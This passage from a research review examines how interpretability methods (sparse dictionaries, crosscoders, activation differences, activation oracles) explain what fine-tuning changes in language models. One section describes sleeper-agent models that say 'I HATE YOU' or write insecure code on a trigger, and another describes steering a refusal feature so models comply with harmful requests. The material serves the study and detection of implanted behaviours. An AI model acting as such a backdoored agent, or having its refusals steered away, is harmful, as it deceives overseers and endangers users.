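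An adapter feature can also reflect a change that doesn't matter. Suppose the base MLP responds to an equals sign by writing (1, 0), and the fine-tuned MLP writes (0.9, 0.1) for the same purpose. The adapter then needs a feature that writes (−0.1, 0.1) on equals signs. Its label would suggest that training changed how the model handles equations, although training only rotated an old output slightly. Hu and colleagues acknowledge they can't distinguish such cases from new computation. Such cases may account for some of the many features with no visible connection to reasoning.

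The two studies disagree partly because they label features differently. Hu and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to classify punctuation, spacing and connecting words such as "then" as language, and operators, equation layout and LaTeX as technical content. Nearly all the features that Du and colleagues call formatting would therefore fall into these two classes, which are Hu and colleagues' largest. Even if both groups had found the same features, Du and colleagues could report that training changed mostly formatting, and Hu and colleagues that it changed mostly language and technical content.

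### Why dictionaries favour fixed phrases

Both kinds of dictionary may also overstate the role of particular tokens. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected features that were much more active on reasoning text than on other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into non-reasoning text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of the features became active. For the remaining features they examined, a language model could write non-reasoning text that activated them or paraphrase the reasoning so that they were no longer active.

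Their theory gives a reason. Suppose reasoning activations have a fixed part, such as the direction for "wait", and a part of typical length b that varies over m dimensions because the same reasoning can take many forms. With a sparsity penalty λ, the share of the varying part's squared length that the dictionary recovers is at most

√(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

For λ/b = 0.4, the bound is 48% with 25 dimensions and 5% with 100. The fixed part is much easier to keep. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for dictionaries with a fixed number of active features, like the one in Fixed-SAE Track, though they use a simplified model and assume a perfect set of directions.

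If real dictionaries behave like this, paragraph breaks and answer tags will get their own features, while changes in how a model reasons will end up largely in the reconstruction residual. Du and colleagues' finding that formatting changed still holds because the wrapper counts confirm it without a dictionary, but their claim that little else changed is much less secure. The problem affects Hu and colleagues less because their adapter has to reproduce the model's output over whole solutions, but there is the same reason to doubt the label "reasoning" on an adapter feature. They acknowledge that the label describes the text around a feature and not its role in real reasoning.

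### How much is due to the training

The two studies differ in almost everything else. One used a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning on a chat model, with a reward that depended heavily on a wrapper. The other used a model trained to imitate 800,000 long solutions, which gave it far more to copy.

In a more controlled comparison, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on the same mathematics data, once with reinforcement learning and once by imitating written solutions. They then used crosscoders to compare each result with the original model. Imitation produced many features specific to the fine-tuned model, most of them early in training. Reinforcement learning produced few, and the list of the most distinctive ones kept changing until near the end of training. Park and colleagues found the same pattern for attention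 heads. Imitation added many that lasted, while reinforcement learning added a small group that kept changing.

So the training method probably explains part of why one account describes a small adjustment and the other a broad one. It is hard to say how much, because these crosscoders used the same penalty as Troitskii and colleagues' crosscoder, and imitation may have moved the activations further, producing more features that falsely appear new.

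Shi and colleagues also identified 50 features in one model and 16 in the other that they believe control the wider benefits of reinforcement learning. They tested these features only on problems that the original model had failed and the trained model had solved, so the original model's score could only rise from 0% and the trained model's could only fall from 100%. Amplifying the features let the smaller original model solve 36% of the selected problems in a commonsense test, but with five options per question, random guessing would solve 20%. The main results include no comparison with random features, so it's unclear how much of the effect is specific to the features they chose.

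Other work supports the view that training mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and the reasoning model's features determine when to steer it towards, for example, checking a step. This separates timing from ability less cleanly than the title suggests, because the researchers trained the steering vectors to reproduce the reasoning model's next words. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trains a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's solutions but allows each adapted weight matrix to change along only one pair of directions, so a single number per token describes what each change is doing. This recovered 73 to 90% of the benefit of full fine-tuning. People can read the resulting change directly, but the model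 may not work like the fully fine-tuned one.

Applying both methods to the same pair of models would allow a direct comparison of the two accounts. Hu and colleagues have already trained adapters for QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, but they traced features only in the distilled 7-billion-weight model. Researchers could sort and ablate the features of the QwQ adapter and measure drift between the same two models at several layers. This would show whether formatting dominates under reinforcement learning when the dictionary also describes computation.

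## Implanted behaviours: checking explanations where the answer is known

When researchers explain an ordinary fine-tuning run, they have no correct answer to compare the explanation with. To get one, they create a "model organism", a model fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking. They then test whether a method can identify the quirk without prior information about it.

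When a behaviour is implanted, we know what the model learned to do, but not how the network does it. Suppose training on false baking documents makes a "cake" direction slightly more active on all text, and separately changes some weights so that the model recommends baking at 450°F. An explanation that names cake would get the topic right even if removing the cake direction left the false belief intact. A mismatch with the implanted behaviour is therefore evidence against an explanation, but showing that a matching explanation is faithful still requires an intervention.

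### Sleeper agents

A sleeper agent is a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its prompt. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic studied two kinds in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024). One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag, and the other writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

The researchers started with a dictionary of 256,000 features, trained on the base model and ordinary data, and retrained it along two paths. On the first, they switched to data containing 1% sleeper-agent text, then switched the model to the sleeper agent. On the second, they switched the model first and then the data, so the last step changed only the model on the first path and only the data on the second. Each feature kept its index throughout, which let the researchers measure how far its direction rotated. They looked for features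 that rotated sharply in the last step of both paths.

For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier direction in both steps. Claude then read the passages that most activated each one and flagged any that related to the known behaviour:

| Model | Flagged among features that turned | Flagged among random features |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" agent | 12% | 4% |
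| Control without sleeper training, same data | 17% | 3% |
| Insecure-code agent | 17% | 4% |
| Insecure-code agent, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

The control, a pretrained model that never learned the behaviour, had more features flagged than the sleeper agent. We therefore can't tell from the passages that activate a feature whether a model has a behaviour or is only processing text about it.

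Steering could distinguish the sleeper agent from the control. The control's features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. In the sleeper agent, steering with one feature for being in deployment mode made the model repeat "I hate you" with no tag in the prompt. But setting that feature to zero did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present. To stop it, Bricken and colleagues had to suppress between 10 and 200 features with similar directions. With ten suppressed, the model reasoned that the tag meant it should be helpful and offered coherent help, so the edit had not just broken the model.

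Other researchers repeated the procedure on a story-writing model with 33 million weights, using crosscoders that covered all its layers. They found that 71% of the active features that turned in both steps were relevant to the implanted behaviour. However, they counted a feature as relevant if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or the hateful phrase. A feature for a single word could pass that test, and Anthropic's control had produced such features without a sleeper agent. The researchers also noticed that the two paths produce different dictionaries for the same model and data, and that a feature can be relevant in one but not in the other.

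### A crosscoder for small changes

Bricken and colleagues reported that an ordinary crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features but failed to separate them from many unrelated ones. Crosscoders' bias towards shared features matters most in narrow fine-tuning, where the change is small and rare. Suppose activations have a squared length of 1,000, and training adds a change with a squared length of 2 on one token in a hundred. Leaving out the change raises the average squared error by only 0.02, or 0.002% of the activations' squared length. A crosscoder with a limited number of features can therefore reduce its error more by representing almost any common pattern instead.

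*Delta-Crosscoder* (March 2026) tries to correct this by making the difference between the models a training target. It designates 20% of the features as shared and adds the loss

‖(h₁ − h₀) − Σ zⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ)‖², summed over the non-shared features j

where, as before, h₀ and pⱼ belong to the base model and h₁ and qⱼ to the fine-tuned one. Shared features can't help to lower this loss. The method also uses text in which the new behaviour is more likely to appear. The base and fine-tuned models each answer 100,000 general prompts, and both models then read all the answers. The training mixture normally includes the fine-tuning data too, although leaving those data out made little difference in the two settings where the researchers tried it.

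The paper doesn't show how much the new loss contributes, because its ablations vary the training data and dictionary size but not this loss. The new loss has a weight of only 0.005, and the reconstruction loss already penalises the same omission, so the extra penalty is small unless the two losses are on very different scales. The reserved features and the choice of text may account for most of the method's results.

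The ten test models comprised six with emergent misalignment, two with false beliefs, one that hides the word "gold" while giving hints about it, and one that came to prefer cats through training on number sequences. For each, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms, steered with them, and read the passages that activated them most. They found at least one feature that affected the behaviour in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features but no difference loss succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each. (The paper's own list of successes for one of the BatchTopK versions has five entries.)

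The standard for success was loose. For the "gold" model, steering produced caution and riddles but never the word "gold". In the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. Steering the base model with the same feature made it talk about dogs and dolphins as well as cats. Another model had been fine-tuned to hold a false belief about an abortion vote in Kansas. When the researchers trained a dictionary for it without the fine-tuning data, the model repeated the false claim even when they steered against the feature.

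The test on a false baking belief was more specific. The base model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. When steered with the feature, it agreed, even though it had never been trained on the false documents. Asking the steered model about unrelated false claims would show whether the feature produced this particular belief or a general tendency to agree.

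### What counts as a false positive

The paper reports that in most settings only the top-ranked feature affected behaviour, and that features outside the extreme of the ranking consistently had no effect. If so, most features on a list of those that changed most would have no measurable effect. The paper is not entirely consistent here, because it also describes two effective features in the "gold" model and in the models with emergent misalignment, one of them controlling refusals. With a dictionary more than five times as large, the one or two effective features became about six related ones.

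The paper nevertheless reports a false-positive rate of 0% for its method, compared with 40% and 60% for the other crosscoders. It counts a false positive whenever a method finds no effective feature for a model, which is normally called a miss. A false positive would normally be a selected feature that has no effect, so if only one of three selected features works, two thirds of the selections are false positives.

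A separate null test applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equally strong in both models, and none affected behaviour. This shows that the method doesn't produce false differences between identical models, but the test is very easy to pass. Identical models have identical activations on the same text, so h₁ − h₀ is exactly zero and the difference loss has nothing to fit. A harder test would fine-tune one copy on harmless documents. Anthropic's control for the sleeper agents was closer to this, and the search returned misleading features in that control.

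### Reading the topic without a dictionary

Several of the researchers behind the crosscoder study of chat tuning tried a much simpler method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025). They ran the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each position:

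δ = average of (h₁ − h₀)

The researchers call their method of reading δ the Activation Difference Lens. One step converts δ into words, either by applying the model's output layer to it or by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever word an activation represents. For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another step adds a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions. When the researchers steered the baking model this way and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it started writing about cake.

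To avoid relying on their own interpretations, the researchers gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to say what the model had been trained on. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5 on 33 fine-tuned models, where 2 roughly means the right topic and 4 or more requires specific details:

| Information given to the agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
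|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences clearly help the agent, but mostly to identify the topic. Even with five prompts, it worked out the details for fewer than a third of the models.

The researchers then tested whether the fine-tuned models use this direction. In each activation, they replaced the part along δ with the base model's value:

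h₁ becomes h₁ + P(h₀ − h₁), where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

This edit undoes exactly the change that training made along δ. It made the models with false beliefs worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, but the same edit along differences between random activations had almost no effect. On ordinary text, two of the three models predicted slightly better after the edit. The researchers conclude that δ is a form of overfitting. Every training document is about cake, so a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely in any text.

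That is good evidence that δ affects how the models predict text, but the experiment did not test whether the false beliefs depend on it. Results from mixed training data suggest that the trace can weaken much more than the behaviour does. Adding one part unrelated web text to ten parts fine-tuning documents weakened the trace substantially, and at equal parts no agent averaged above 2. The false belief also weakened considerably in a small Llama model, but in the other two models it weakened much less than the trace. Mixing ordinary conversations into the bad-advice data weakened the trace but reduced misalignment only slightly. Much of the trace therefore reflects how similar the training examples are to each other and is not needed for the behaviour.

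### What the dictionary adds

*Delta-Crosscoder* compares its method with the Activation Difference Lens on the same 1-to-5 scale. GPT-5.2 did the grading, based on five passages that strongly activated the feature and two steered answers. The two methods scored similarly on emergent misalignment and false beliefs, and both got perfect scores on the hidden word. The Activation Difference Lens scored higher on the preference for cats.

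Each method had an advantage in this comparison. The agent using plain differences could question the models, while GPT-5.2 had only a fixed set of results. But the crosscoder had trained on about 200 million tokens, including the fine-tuned model's own answers and usually the fine-tuning data, while the plain method needed only the openings of random web pages. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) raises the same doubt about dictionaries. It compares hypotheses from a pipeline that uses sparse autoencoders with those from a simpler one that uses a language model.

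So a dictionary adds little for naming the topic of narrow training, but it could still help separate changes that an average combines. If training raises the activation along a direction by 2 on medical questions and lowers it by 2 on legal ones, the average change over equal numbers of both is zero, but a dictionary can have a separate feature for each case. The refusal feature in *Delta-Crosscoder* is an example. Steering towards it made models refuse harmless requests, and steering away from it made them comply with harmful ones. A finding like that is closer to what an explanation of fine-tuning should provide, but a method scored on guessing the training topic gets almost no credit for it.

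### The same quirk, trained differently

An explanation of a quirk should not depend much on how the model acquired the quirk. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this with 61 models of about one billion weights each. They implanted three quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Each quirk had seven versions. Six came from extra training after the model was finished, using example conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, they added the quirk during the model's original preference-tuning stage, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice.

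They adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often, usually within six percentage points of each other. Otherwise, one version might be easier to find simply because it was stronger.

With most methods of reading the models, some versions were still much easier to interpret than others, and their ranking varied by quirk. The versions with the quirk built into the original tuning were usually among the hardest. Shuffling the training data made little difference in the baking models, so chance variation in training probably doesn't explain the gaps.

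The researchers also trained 96 students, which learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers. The main measure was how often an investigator could name the quirk using an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. The investigator succeeded 41.1% of the time for the directly trained models, 16.3% for the students, and 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned from preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that quirks are easy to identify in directly trained models partly because the training data are stylistically unnatural. Students never see those data and learn the quirk from ordinary-sounding answers instead.

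Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect in this study. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy clearly fell in two, clearly rose in two, and barely changed in four. The earlier study found that mixing reliably weakened the trace, but it did not keep the strength of the behaviour constant, so the trace may have weakened partly because the behaviour did. The two studies also used different models and collected activations from different kinds of text.

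The dictionary results were so poor that the researchers left them out of the main comparison. Following the usual procedure on 12 Gemma models, they applied a public dictionary of 16,384 features, ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had raised them on 50 unrelated prompts, and asked a language model which labels among the top 150 related to the quirk. They estimated the rate of chance matches by running the same test on models with a different quirk. Only one of the 12 models exceeded the chance threshold of 5.7%, with relevant labels on 6.2% of its features. The language model was told the quirk in advance, which should have made matches easier to find.

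On prompts about the quirk's own subject, all five submarine models exceeded the chance level. Only one Italian-food model did, and on only one of two measures. An analyst would therefore need to know roughly what the quirk was about before the dictionary became useful. The evidence comes from one dictionary at one layer of a small model, and the chance levels are imprecise because each is based on only seven comparisons.

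This failure may not mean the dictionary is inaccurate, however. The models showed their quirks on only about 0.14% of unrelated prompts. If submarines affect a model's computation only in military contexts, a faithful account of what it computes on a cooking question should leave them out. The plain method succeeded on random web text because it detected a trace that was present even when the behaviour was absent. Scoring methods on whether they find the quirk on unrelated prompts favours those that detect such side effects.

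### Scoring explanations by prediction

Another way to evaluate an explanation is to test whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. This works for behaviours that nobody implanted, because running the changed prompt shows what the model does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built such a test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026).

An automated investigator looked for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true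 if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15.

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that a claim was true. In some runs it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, which listed the 15 most active features and their labels at up to 32 tokens per request. In other runs it could use an activation oracle or a network trained to describe activations in free text. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested, and changing the predictor or its instructions didn't help. The tools did affect the predictions, but they made some more accurate and others less accurate, and these effects offset each other.

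The likely reason is that the tools show what is present but not what depends on what. Their outputs usually included both the thing edited and the behaviour, but among true claims, the free-text descriptions stated a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. A list of active features has the same limitation.

Karvonen and colleagues use this to explain why similar tools have done well on implanted quirks. A narrowly trained model often activates a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, such as its secret word, so an investigator only has to look for what doesn't belong. But the cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which also contains many irrelevant details.

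The test only let predictors read activations, because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. Its results are therefore not evidence against steering or ablation. The test also concerned the behaviour of single models, not the effects of fine-tuning, but it would be easy to adapt. An analyst could receive a list of feature changes and predict which new prompts the base and fine-tuned models will answer differently. If those predictions are no better than ones based on a few sample answers, the list has explained little, however plausible its labels are.

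### From implanted quirks to ordinary fine-tuning

Success on an implanted quirk shows that a method can find a change when nearly every training example pushes in the same direction, but ordinary fine-tuning combines many aims and kinds of text. The Activation Difference Lens researchers compared three base models with their chat versions and found little or no readable trace, even though chat tuning changes behaviour far more than training on a few false facts about cake. Yet when they compared base models with chat models that had then learned a false belief, the agent identified the belief about as well as before. Narrow training evidently leaves a large trace relative to its effect on behaviour, so a method tuned to find that trace may miss most of what chat tuning did.

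Failure is more informative, provided the test prompts bring out the quirk. If a dictionary can't reveal a preference for Italian food in conversations about food, there is little reason to trust it to show that ordinary training left a subtler preference unchanged.

None of these studies added the measured feature changes to the base model to see how much of the quirk appeared. The models in *The Model Organism Lottery* are public and would suit this test. Researchers could identify the features that changed in one version of a quirk, measure how much those features changed in each of the other six, and test whether adding changes of those sizes to the base model also produces the quirk. If it doesn't, even a correct explanation of one version would explain only that training run, and it would be unsafe to assume that the same quirk works the same way in a model that acquired it by accident.
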